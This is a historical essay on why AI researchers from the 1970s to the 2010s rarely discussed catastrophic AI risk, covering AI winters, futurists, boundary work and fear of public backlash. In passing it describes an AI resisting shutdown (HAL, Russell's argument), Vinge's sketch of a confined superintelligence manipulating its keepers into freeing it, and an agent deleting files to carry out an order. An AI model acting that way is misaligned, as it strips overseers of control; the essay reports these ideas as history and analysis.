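Not everyone on the panel believed it. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, thought people with false expectations would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander, who represented DARPA, expected government funding to continue. The agency had cut back speech recognition research sharply in the late 1970s, but he put the chances of another such cut at "nil". B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", which he thought might be healthier than the boom.

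Mitchell Waldrop, then a reporter for *Science*, raised a different problem. He had just come from a seminar run by Isaac Asimov, where members of the public tried to draft a "human impact statement" for AI. He found that they had exaggerated fears as well as exaggerated expectations. They were afraid that the powerful would use computers to watch and manipulate them, that machines would make them superfluous (Waldrop called this the "Frankenstein Anxiety"), and that life would become rigid and impersonal. He told the researchers that there was no point in dismissing such fears as neurotic, and advised them to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" by taking some kind of position as a community. If people expected physicists to be concerned about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, he said, they could reasonably expect AI researchers to think about the human impact of AI.

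These fears were about jobs, surveillance and conformity, so Waldrop's advice bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk. None of the other panellists took up his suggestion, and the questions from the floor were mostly about expert systems, training and the flavour of the conference. The researchers were willing to discuss a disaster for their own field in public but showed much less interest in harm to anyone else, even when a sympathetic reporter told them that addressing it would improve their press coverage. Three years later, Waldrop called for a theory of machine ethics in AAAI's magazine, which suggests that he didn't think they had acted on his advice.

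### The bust and the missing label

McDermott's worst case largely came true. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts found they had to hire new experts to maintain the systems. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff doing this, and few other companies could afford the same. Stuart Russell recalled in The Decoder's *Warnings about runaway expectations are growing louder throughout the AI industry* that the systems "were not making any money".

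Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, as Haigh reports in another Communications of the ACM column, *Between the Booms*. Nobody won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI from 1995 to 2010. Haigh saw no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established professors left the field. But grants became harder to get, so there were fewer opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. The winter was therefore hardest on people without permanent jobs, who also had the most to lose if they sounded like cranks.

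Some people had started to drop the AI label before the bust. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from a large company said its four-person AI group was "trying to drop the term 'AI'" to manage expectations. Alan Mackworth, AAAI's president, told Boyd (2005) that afterwards "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers". An earlier president, Bruce Buchanan, told Janega (2000) that the field had learned to deliver before making big claims. Janega added that AI experts were playing down their field's promise even as they quietly brought its products into people's lives.

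Some work went without the AI label for reasons other than embarrassment. Researchers on neural networks called their work machine learning or pattern recognition partly because the leading AI laboratories had defined AI in a way that excluded it. A group at IBM that made great progress in speech recognition never thought of its work as AI. Chuck Thorpe, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, complained to Janega that "as soon as something works, it's no longer considered artificial intelligence".

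In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Santilli quotes, Bostrom suggested that the field's early history had left many mainstream researchers reluctant to be associated with overly grand ambitions. He cited Nilsson, who complained that concern for "respectability" had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers". Nilsson thought it had moved them away from attempts at human-level intelligence and towards programs that help people think. Brooks (2018) thinks that the hope of human-level intelligence drew most people into AI during its first sixty years, and that their failure to get anywhere near it shows how hard the goal is. If so, researchers may have turned to narrower projects because the larger one was too difficult, and not to protect their reputations. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the failures that damaged AI's reputation also showed how difficult the problem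 was.

### How a warning came to sound like hype

The winters could have discouraged warnings in the following way:

1. Someone who warns that AI may escape human control assumes that people will one day build AI capable of doing so.
2. Researchers and sponsors had learned to distrust anyone who said that such AI was coming, because earlier forecasts had failed and the field had suffered for them.
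3. Listeners who reject the forecast have no reason to consider the warning that depends on it.
4. The speaker therefore looks like one more person overselling AI, even though the message is meant to be alarming rather than attractive.

In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970, he had postponed his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. Anyone who remembered those dates had reason to discount his warning as well as his forecast.

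Darrach's 1970 *Life* article also combined the two, reporting that Minsky predicted a human-level machine within eight years and worried about losing control of it. Muehlhauser found in histories of the field that Minsky vehemently denied making the prediction and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. This makes Minsky's reported remarks about danger less trustworthy too. The episode also gave AI researchers a good reason to avoid speculating about powerful machines in front of journalists.

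Researchers could warn about AI risk without predicting when it would arrive. Turing thought the danger might be a thousand years away, and Chalmers argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion was worth thinking about. A researcher in 1990 could have said much the same without promising rapid progress. But a warning about the distant future gives people little reason to act now, so anyone who wanted action had an incentive to predict an earlier date, which made the warning sound like the hype that preceded the AI winters.

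### Did the winters silence talk of danger?

Schank, Buchanan, Mackworth and Nilsson were all talking about promises, and none of them said that fear of another winter had kept him from discussing danger. A shortage of money can evidently push researchers towards hype as well as away from it. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that in the days when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

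The best evidence that the AI winters affected talk of danger comes from the archives. In *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Powell (2023) reconstructs a June 1972 meeting on the social implications of machine intelligence. Ten men, nearly all from AI research or related industries, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Michie organised the meeting with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine among the readings. In a questionnaire given on the first day and again on the last, he asked the participants when machines would approach adult human intelligence and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

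The group listed risks that would look familiar today, including "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", political megalomaniacs with AI at their disposal, and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. To address loss of control, they proposed research on programs that could understand other programs. They then signed a joint conclusion that the field needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate".

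Powell argues that the claim that it was too early was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding. Her evidence is a change in Michie's plans. In April 1971 he planned to discuss only threats, under the heading of the researcher's "social responsibility". By February 1972 he was fighting Lighthill, whose report he knew would shift money away from Michie's laboratory. When the meeting took place, "responsibility" had become "implications" and the agenda covered benefits as well as risks. The change is suggestive, but Powell says only that the Lighthill report might have influenced it, and she cites no letter in which Michie gives the report as his reason.

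Michie kept trying to get his colleagues to discuss social risks after Lighthill had singled out his research for criticism and his funding had suffered badly, which counts against the idea that funding cuts silenced him. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried to organise a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but couldn't find enough money or participants. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, the banker who had attended the meeting as a lay assessor, told him that the other members had shown little support for continuing. McCarthy was optimistic. He expected AI itself to help people understand the consequences of different policies, which made it reasonable to wait.

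Some researchers also discussed AI risk during the real winter, after 1987. Weld and Etzioni's "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)" and the first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook both appeared while conference attendance was still falling. But both raised the subject modestly, as one would expect if researchers were penalized for grand claims.

### Why was the boom of the early 1980s quiet too?

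Hardly anyone in the field talked about superintelligence, favourably or otherwise, during the boom of the early 1980s, even though funding was plentiful. A DARPA official told Schank the agency had more money than there were researchers to spend it on. This suggests that fear of losing money does not explain the silence.

Expert systems raised little concern about catastrophic risk, probably mainly because they did not look like a step towards general AI. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about useful programs for narrow tasks. The first version of XCON, for example, had 480 rules for configuring computers and was unlikely to make anyone worry about AI seizing power. A 1984 article in *Fortune* said that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many conventional programs.

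The money also drew researchers away from general intelligence, which left them little reason to ask what it might do. Schank complained that researchers had forgotten they were there to do science and were leaving to build products. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly said in MIT News' *Rethinking artificial intelligence* that since the 1980s there had been far more interest in getting software to market. Minsky, quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, lamented that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

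Some warnings about AI were welcome. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most responsible for expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Haigh describes his campaign as hugely successful. A warning that America might fail to build AI was a reason to fund AI researchers, unlike a warning about what would happen if they succeeded.

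Memories of the 1970s may have restrained older researchers even during the boom, since McDermott described them as the uneasy ones. But many people who joined the field in the early 1980s had never experienced a funding cut, and they did not raise the alarm either.

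## Why did science fiction and futurism put researchers off the subject?

From the 1970s until about 2012, most of the people who spoke at length about dangerous AI were novelists, inventors or futurists. Researchers encountered the idea alongside robot uprisings, digital immortality and predicted dates for the end of the human era. These associations made it embarrassing to discuss, and people who set out to build human-level AI in the 2000s remember colleagues rolling their eyes. But the futurists also gave researchers some fair reasons to work on other things.

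### HAL and the laws of robotics

Asimov's robot stories and Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) did much to shape the popular picture of a dangerous machine. HAL, the computer in *2001*, turns on the astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect him, which is close to step 4 of Russell's argument. But HAL also has a soothing voice and something like feelings, which Russell's argument doesn't require. A researcher who knew nobody could build anything like HAL could easily conclude there was nothing to worry about.

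The film was still the standard comparison four decades later. A group of AI scientists met in February 2009 to discuss the long-term future, and *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009) reported that they agreed "we are a long way from Hal". The article ran with a photograph of a robot that plugs itself in to recharge, captioned "Servant now, master later?" Anyone who talked to a reporter about loss of control could expect similar coverage.

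### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught in the department of mathematical sciences at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He called this moment the Singularity because existing ways of thinking about the future would stop working there. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

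The paper contains more argument about control than its reputation suggests. Vinge thought Good had described the intelligence explosion correctly but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences", and he considered three ways of staying safe:

- **Locking the machine up.** Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.
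- **Building in rules, like Asimov's laws.** Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.
- **Banning the research.** The economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

He concluded that human extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the scariest, given how people treat animals.

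Few AI researchers would have presented these arguments the way Vinge did. He cited novels alongside technical papers and suggested that large computer networks might "wake up". He thought science-fiction writers had perhaps been the first to feel the Singularity's effects, because they could no longer imagine what would come after it when planning their stories. He also reported the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years.

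### Moravec, Kurzweil and Joy

Hans Moravec, who founded a very large robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, had the best credentials of the futurists. In his book *Robot*, he compared people to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals wiped out within a few thousand years after North and South America joined. He argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots' output might support people in comfort for a long time, but he expected robots to succeed humanity eventually.

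Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a future in which people gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology. He gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Bill Joy got that estimate, and much of his alarm, from the same source. He met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998, read a partial preprint of the book, and decided that Kurzweil was understating the danger. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make people extinct. He thought all three shared the danger of self-replication, because "a bomb is blown up only once" but one robot can become many. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by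 about 2030 as they were in 2000, which he thought would be enough to realise Kurzweil's and Moravec's dreams.

Joy was hard to dismiss as a crank, because he had co-founded Sun Microsystems and written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. Karin (2000), the director of a US supercomputing partnership, noted in a reply to the essay that Joy had also co-chaired the President's advisory committee on information technology. But Joy described himself as "more a computer architect than a scientist", and said he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. His forecast for robots rested mainly on faster hardware, although he complained in the same essay that after twenty years he still couldn't make ordinary software reliable.

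Joy's choice of sources didn't help either. The passage that first disturbed him, reprinted in Kurzweil's book, was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Kaczynski argued that people would come to depend on machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide", which is nearly the point that *Life* had attributed to Minsky in 1970. Joy also brought in the Borg from *Star Trek*, a novel about an engineered plague, and "gray goo", the nanotechnologists' name for tiny replicators that devour the biosphere.

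### The Singularity Institute and its summits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to *Are you feeling it?*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review article on the history of AGI, the institute soon dedicated itself to preventing AI catastrophes, and the investor Peter Thiel was an early benefactor. The institute was one of the few organisations of its time focused mainly on catastrophic AI risk. But it was named after Vinge's idea of the singularity, it was outside the universities, and much of its argument appeared on websites that academics had no professional reason to read.

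The Singularity Summits, which Globaia, a critic of the movement, dates from 2006 to 2012, brought Yudkowsky's concerns to a wider audience, along with many other ideas. The speakers included academics such as Chalmers, but also people who expected to live forever. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a prominent figure in these circles, wrote in 2010 that people would develop "spacetime engineering" and a scientific "future magic". An outsider had no quick way to tell which of these ideas deserved attention.

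Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave a talk at that year's summit. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a reprinted magazine profile, describes him walking to the podium as if trying to control his nerves. He said he would discuss approaches to building "AGI", but stalled before saying the term.

### "The lunatic fringe"

The term that Hassabis stumbled over was only a few years old. Goertzel wanted a title for a book about machines that could do many different things, rather than just play poker or turn text into speech. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, suggested adding the word "general" to "artificial intelligence". Legg explains in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025) that he was thinking of a field of study, "the old dream of AI". He learned afterwards that someone had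 already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security.

Calling the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI) did not make it respectable. Legg told MIT Technology Review around 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that even in 2010 DeepMind's founders met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, remembered AGI as a dirty word. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers".

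These are founders' memories of having been right when others were wrong, and people tend to embellish such memories over time. But Andrew Ng, who was on the other side, confirmed the attitude when he told MIT Technology Review that he had thought the idea loony. In the same article, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers as lead researcher at AI Impacts, described something close to a taboo. She said she had regarded superintelligence as something "you definitely shouldn't mention if you want to be taken seriously in public".

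Hassabis's recollections are different. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024), he says that when DeepMind started "still nobody was working on it, really". In an interview transcribed by Versolexis, he said everyone had thought AI was a dead end. McDowell (2026) quotes him as saying that the investors who heard his plan to "solve intelligence" in 2010 were "quite confused". Neglect, disbelief and confusion would all have left him with few colleagues even if nobody was afraid to speak.

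The stigma didn't keep AGI entirely out of the field's institutions. In the letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng recalls co-organising a workshop on human-level AI in the mid-2000s at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, when the topic was already controversial. Goertzel helped to start an annual AGI conference in 2008 and often coordinated it with the AAAI and IJCAI meetings. Some established researchers also accepted the futurists' central premise. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reports that David McAllester, an AAAI fellow who had taught at MIT and Cornell, thought it inevitable that intelligent machines would design better versions of themselves. Researchers who mentioned AGI risked ridicule, which matters much more to a student looking for a job than to a professor like McAllester.

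### Boundary work

Scientists were distancing themselves from activities they found embarrassing long before AI existed. The sociologist Gieryn (1983) named this habit "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had largely failed to find a feature that separates science from everything else, so Gieryn looked at how scientists draw the line in practice. He defined boundary work as attributing selected characteristics to science in order to mark some other activity as non-science. Scientists do it to gain authority and resources, to deny them to rivals, and to protect their autonomy from politicians.

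Scientists describe science differently depending on what they are contrasting it with. In Victorian England, the physicist John Tyndall told audiences that science was empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, and theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was being dishonest, because science is all of these things and Tyndall emphasised whichever suited the occasion. Boundary work can therefore be sincere, and identifying it doesn't settle whether the scientist was right.

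The closest parallel to the singularity in Gieryn's work is phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists accused phrenologists of putting a quasi-religious mission ahead of the search for knowledge, making claims too vague to test, and bypassing experts to appeal to the public. When measurements contradicted George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, he replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also compared himself to Galileo. The university denied Combe its chair of logic, and he failed to get a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science.

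Critics have made all three complaints about singularity talk. The comparison with phrenology is unflattering to the futurists, because phrenology was mostly wrong. But the anatomists, though right about the movement, also rejected some ideas worth keeping. According to Gieryn, scientists later took some of the ideas of its founder, Franz Joseph Gall, into legitimate physiology.

### The Rapture and "too much science fiction"

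In July 2009, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, told The New York Times that "technologists are replacing religion". He described this as a development of the previous five to eight years and said their ideas resonated in some ways with the Rapture, the belief, common among American evangelicals, that the faithful will be swept up to heaven before the end of the world.

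Taken alone, Horvitz's remark is a clear example of boundary work. He put singularity talk on the religious side of Tyndall's line between science and religion without saying which of its claims were false. The comparison had some basis, since Kurzweil was offering something like eternal life. But Horvitz had organised the AAAI panel, and he told the same reporter that computer scientists must respond to the idea of superintelligent machines. He had felt that the association would eventually have to make some sort of statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati". He was bringing the question into the field while keeping its best-known advocates out. That fits Gieryn's theory better than simple avoidance would, because a profession that wants authority over a subject can't leave it to amateurs for ever.

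Yoshua Bengio's remark that people were worried because they "read too much science fiction" is harder to interpret. It is known only from David Krueger's recollection, and Bengio, who now campaigns to reduce these risks, gave other arguments at the time. The remark would not have explained Krueger's own worry. Krueger writes in The Real AI that he had thought of AI as "pure science fiction, literally" until 2007, when he met a fan of Kurzweil at college and learned that people did research on it. He became alarmed in late 2012, when he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. He had assumed that human-level AI was at least a century away, but after the course it seemed more like a couple of decades.

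Fiction had made the danger easier for Joy to ignore, too. He wrote that he had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, until he heard someone he respected argue that they were a near-term possibility. Later he wondered why he had never worried before about robot disasters, which were common in the films and books he had grown up with.

### Rejecting paradise and extinction together

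Many of the best-known futurists were optimists. Kurzweil expected near-immortality, and Moravec was cheerful about robots replacing people. Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis had already said that he would accept a body of silicon if it let him live to 200.

Joy and Kurzweil both expected machines to surpass people soon, though Joy feared this and Kurzweil welcomed it. A researcher who didn't expect it could therefore dismiss them both. Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, for example, told The New York Times that he had gone into the 2009 meeting thinking that "Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were far off in their predictions".

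That was logical up to a point, but wrongly rejecting a warning of extinction does more harm than wrongly rejecting a promise of paradise, because it leaves people unprepared for a disaster rather than pleasantly surprised. Suspicion of wishful thinking also applies much better to Kurzweil's hopes of immortality than to Joy's fears, though predicting doom has its own attractions, such as attention and a sense of importance.

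### Was it fair to judge the idea by its company?

Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. The quality of Vinge's argument about confinement doesn't depend on whether a novelist or a Turing Award winner makes it. Researchers who disliked the futurists could also have found the central ideas elsewhere, since Wiener published his in *Science* and Good was a respected statistician.

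But nobody has time to examine every prediction of the end of the world, and a source's record is a reasonable guide to which ones are worth reading, even if it doesn't settle whether they are true. By 1993 that record included Simon's missed forecasts, and Vinge conceded that Platt had a point. Joy's essay made claims about nanotechnology, engineered plagues and robot evolution as well as AI, and doubts about any of these would have made readers more doubtful of the rest.

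The futurists also offered little that anyone could check. Vinge did better than most by giving dates, and he added that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would probably begin to level off in the early 2000s. But people who expected no Singularity also forecast steady hardware improvement, so seeing it continue could not have persuaded them. Legg admitted to MIT Technology Review that he hadn't had "an especially clear definition" of AGI when he named it. Goertzel doubts that language models could reach human level, but he said of the idea that "you can't prove it's not true".

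The forecasts look better now than they did then. Hassabis says that he and Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about twenty years, and in late 2025 Legg guessed that a minimal version was about two years away. Vinge's range runs until 2030. But someone deciding in 1993 whether to trust Vinge could not yet check a forecast for 2030. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has defended the earlier doubters on similar grounds, arguing that it was far from obvious that known methods such as deep learning would work as well as they did when run on faster machines with more data. He thinks that intellectual honesty requires people to change their minds now that they know how well these methods work.

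This defence justifies giving little time to the futurists, but not to the question itself, because researchers could have worked on it without accepting anyone's dates. Whether a machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off doesn't depend on when it is built, and Weld and Etzioni had shown in 1994 that ordinary planning methods could address a small part of the question.

The timing also limits how much futurism can explain. Vinge's essay, the Singularity Institute and the summits all came after 1990, and Horvitz described the quasi-religious enthusiasm as a development of the 2000s, so none of this can have put researchers off in the 1970s and 1980s. Science fiction is old enough to have done so, but Good complained in 1965 that hardly anyone outside it discussed the intelligence explosion. Novelists and futurists dominated the subject by 2000 partly because researchers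 had neglected it.

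## Did researchers fear a backlash against the field?

Some AI researchers feared that talk of danger would turn the public and politicians against their field. By 2016, several prominent researchers were warning of such a backlash in print. Researchers who kept quiet because of this fear are much harder to find, especially before 2009.

Fear of a backlash differs from fear of another AI winter. In a winter, sponsors stop funding the technology because it has disappointed them. In a backlash, people want to ban it, regulate it or cut its grants because they think it works or soon will. A researcher worried about a winter has reason to avoid bold forecasts of any kind, but one worried about a backlash can still make bold promises if they leave out the dangers.

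*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "keep it quiet" among the common objections to raising AI risk. People who make this objection think public discussion may cost the field its research funding, bring in government regulation and perhaps start another AI winter.

### Berg on genetically modified food

Biologists had already been through a backlash. Scientists had halted some experiments that used the new ability to move genes between organisms, because they worried about biohazards. In 1975 the biochemist Paul Berg organised a meeting at Asilomar in California to discuss the technology, which led to guidelines that let the work continue. AAAI deliberately chose the same place for its own meeting in February 2009.

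Berg told The New York Times that scientists should talk to the public early, because once the two sides had dug in, as they had over genetically modified food, people would "talk right past each other". That dispute illustrates what AI researchers might fear, since people opposed the food even though the technology worked. But Berg was arguing for early public discussion, not silence.

Others had reasoned similarly about AI. In 1984 Waldrop advised the field to address the public's Frankenstein fears early, and in 1994 Weld and Etzioni worried that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers made them safe. Fear of a backlash can therefore be a reason to speak up, so showing that a researcher felt it doesn't explain why they kept quiet.

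Berg's two cases only weakly support his advice. The biologists of 1975 talked early, but they also stopped some experiments and accepted rules. Genetically modified food might have met fierce opposition however early the scientists had spoken, because people were being asked to eat it. Tom Mitchell, who attended the 2009 meeting, came away wanting to be more outspoken, but mainly about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting.

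### Luddites and safer cars

After Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking raised the alarm about AI in 2014, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was one of the first AI researchers to respond. University of Washington CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes his main argument, that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". He wrote that a program will no more start doing what it wants than a calculator will start making its own calculations. He added that software at the time couldn't pass a fourth-grade science test. His old department introduced his argument as a refutation of "fear-mongering".

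Etzioni had also co-written the 1994 call to arms. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because the agent in that paper deleted files to carry out an order and had no wishes of its own. But Wiener and Russell also worried about machines that do damage by following orders, so the calculator comparison doesn't address their concern.

In a passage that Russell quotes, Etzioni also compared people who fear killer robots to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and wrote that when people don't know what a technology will do to them, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell takes this as a charge of Luddism and calls it misdirected. He argues that nuclear engineers who want to control a fission reaction aren't Luddites, and that it is hard to believe Turing, Wiener and Minsky were too ignorant about computers to have an opinion.

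A related complaint was that people who warn about AI ignore its benefits. Etzioni gave preventing medical errors and car accidents as examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in an exchange with Musk that "if you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars". The complaint was often wrong about the people giving the warnings. Dafoe and Russell point out that Bostrom, Etzioni's main target, expected enormous benefits if people could keep AI under control. Russell adds that nobody would build the machines without the benefits, and that there won't be any benefits if people don't deal with the risks.

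A better argument is that if warnings slow AI down, people will die in crashes that it could have prevented, and anyone who issues a warning ought to count those deaths. But this assumes that warnings do slow AI down. Russell thinks accidents, rather than warnings, hold a technology back. His example is nuclear power, which added about a tenth as much capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster.

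### The Luddite Award

The bluntest statements about research funding came from outside the field. In June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, held a debate on superintelligence. Its president, Robert Atkinson, agreed that work on safety precautions should start immediately. But ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) reports that he warned that "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or cause a backlash that halted progress. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) reports that he meant government funding. He preferred that researchers present themselves as "responsible scientists who are building safety into this thing".

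The researchers in the debate sounded less worried about their grants. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon asked for more money to build protections into AI. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, said that "not all our colleagues are concerned with safety" and that nobody should leave the matter to AI researchers, whom he called "an arrogant crew". CIO's *The Terminator Question* found it paradoxical that even the most pessimistic scientists on the panel, like the rest, did not want to stop the research.

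That December, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award. The other nine nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots, states that limited automatic licence plate readers, and the Center for Food Safety, for fighting genetically improved food. Atkinson thus had genetically modified food in mind, as Berg did, but drew the opposite lesson. The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) quotes him explaining that the campaign against AI could dry up all funding except money for controlling it. He suggested that no legislator would want to be "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

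ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won its Luddite Award with 27 percent of a public vote. Atkinson conceded that Musk and Hawking weren't Luddites personally, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did, but he still accused them of giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse. In the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* said the award "was dumb when it started, is dumb now".

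Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, wrote that Atkinson seemed to want researchers to hide risks to humanity rather than endanger their funding. (Max Tegmark is an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute.) This is a little unfair to Atkinson, who had supported safety work and objected to how people talked about it. But a researcher who followed his advice would have had to avoid mentioning the possibility of extinction, whatever they believed about it.

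Russell and Tegmark also said Atkinson's fear was unfounded, because AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years when the debate intensified. They cited the billion dollars that Musk and others had just committed to OpenAI. This only partly answers Atkinson, because OpenAI's money was private and he was talking about legislators. Two years was also a short time in which to look for a political backlash.

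### The AI100 report and "tribalism"

AI researchers expressed the same fear more soberly in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Eric Horvitz designed the study, which grew out of the AAAI panel of 2008–2009. The seventeen experts who wrote the report included Etzioni, Rodney Brooks and Milind Tambe, one of the two people who had answered the call to arms in 2001.

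The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, missteps would slow AI down or drive it underground, and hinder work on making it safe. It also said that misunderstandings about AI could "fuel opposition to technologies with the potential to benefit everyone", and that inappropriate regulation would be "a tragic mistake". This is the clearest evidence that leading AI researchers feared a backlash, because they wrote it themselves.

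The panel was open to some criticism of AI. It asked for more public and private money to study AI's effects on society, and wanted to remove legal obstacles for outsiders who examine companies' systems for unfairness or security flaws. It dismissed only the largest danger, writing in its overview that, unlike in the films, there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

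Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, the panel's members were the first serious AI researchers to claim publicly that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared them to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. Because the panel made the claim during a period of extremely rapid progress and gave no argument or evidence for it, he looked for a motive and attributed the statement mainly to tribalism.

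In the panel's defence, its job was to describe life in a typical North American city in 2030, so it had little reason to examine what might happen later. Barbara Grosz, who chaired AI100's standing committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, explained its approach two years after the panel's report, in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018). They say the panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, because it wanted to offer the public a "balanced and sober assessment". They explain that people who see a machine drive a car tend to assume it could also fold the laundry, though the two tasks need very different methods. In their view, general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

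There is also some evidence that such doubts were widespread and sincere. Etzioni asked AAAI fellows, who are distinguished AI researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. A quarter of those who replied said "never", and another 67.5% said in more than 25 years. Dafoe and Russell object that Etzioni didn't ask whether superintelligence would be a threat, and that Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". That is a good reason not to use the survey as evidence that experts weren't worried, but it doesn't affect the quarter who said "never". If that many fellows held this view, a panel of their colleagues could have written the sentence sincerely, without trying to defend their field.

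Still, a 15-year horizon justifies "not on the horizon" but not "probably even possible". The sentence also fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence a few pages later, which says that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. People who believe that can hardly think it impossible in principle for a machine to equal the brain. The text doesn't show why the panel wrote the sentence. It may have meant only the robots of Hollywood films, or it may have written carelessly, since it drafted the sections in a single day at a conference before revising them. Russell may also be right that the panel was playing down its field's ambitions to calm the public.

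### Did anyone admit to keeping quiet for the money?

No mainstream AI researcher seems to have said on record that they thought the danger was real but kept quiet to protect funding. Such a statement would be the best evidence that researchers feared a backlash.

The closest evidence is an anecdote from Yampolskiy, who reports that some senior researchers contacted the writers of a paper about people deliberately designing malevolent AI, concerned about how it might affect the development and funding of AI research. If this is accurate, fear for funding did lead some researchers to discourage others from publishing. But Yampolskiy names neither these researchers nor anyone who holds the "keep it quiet" view, and he doesn't say what the researchers thought of the danger itself. He is also hardly neutral, since he compares AI risk "denial" to the denial of climate change.

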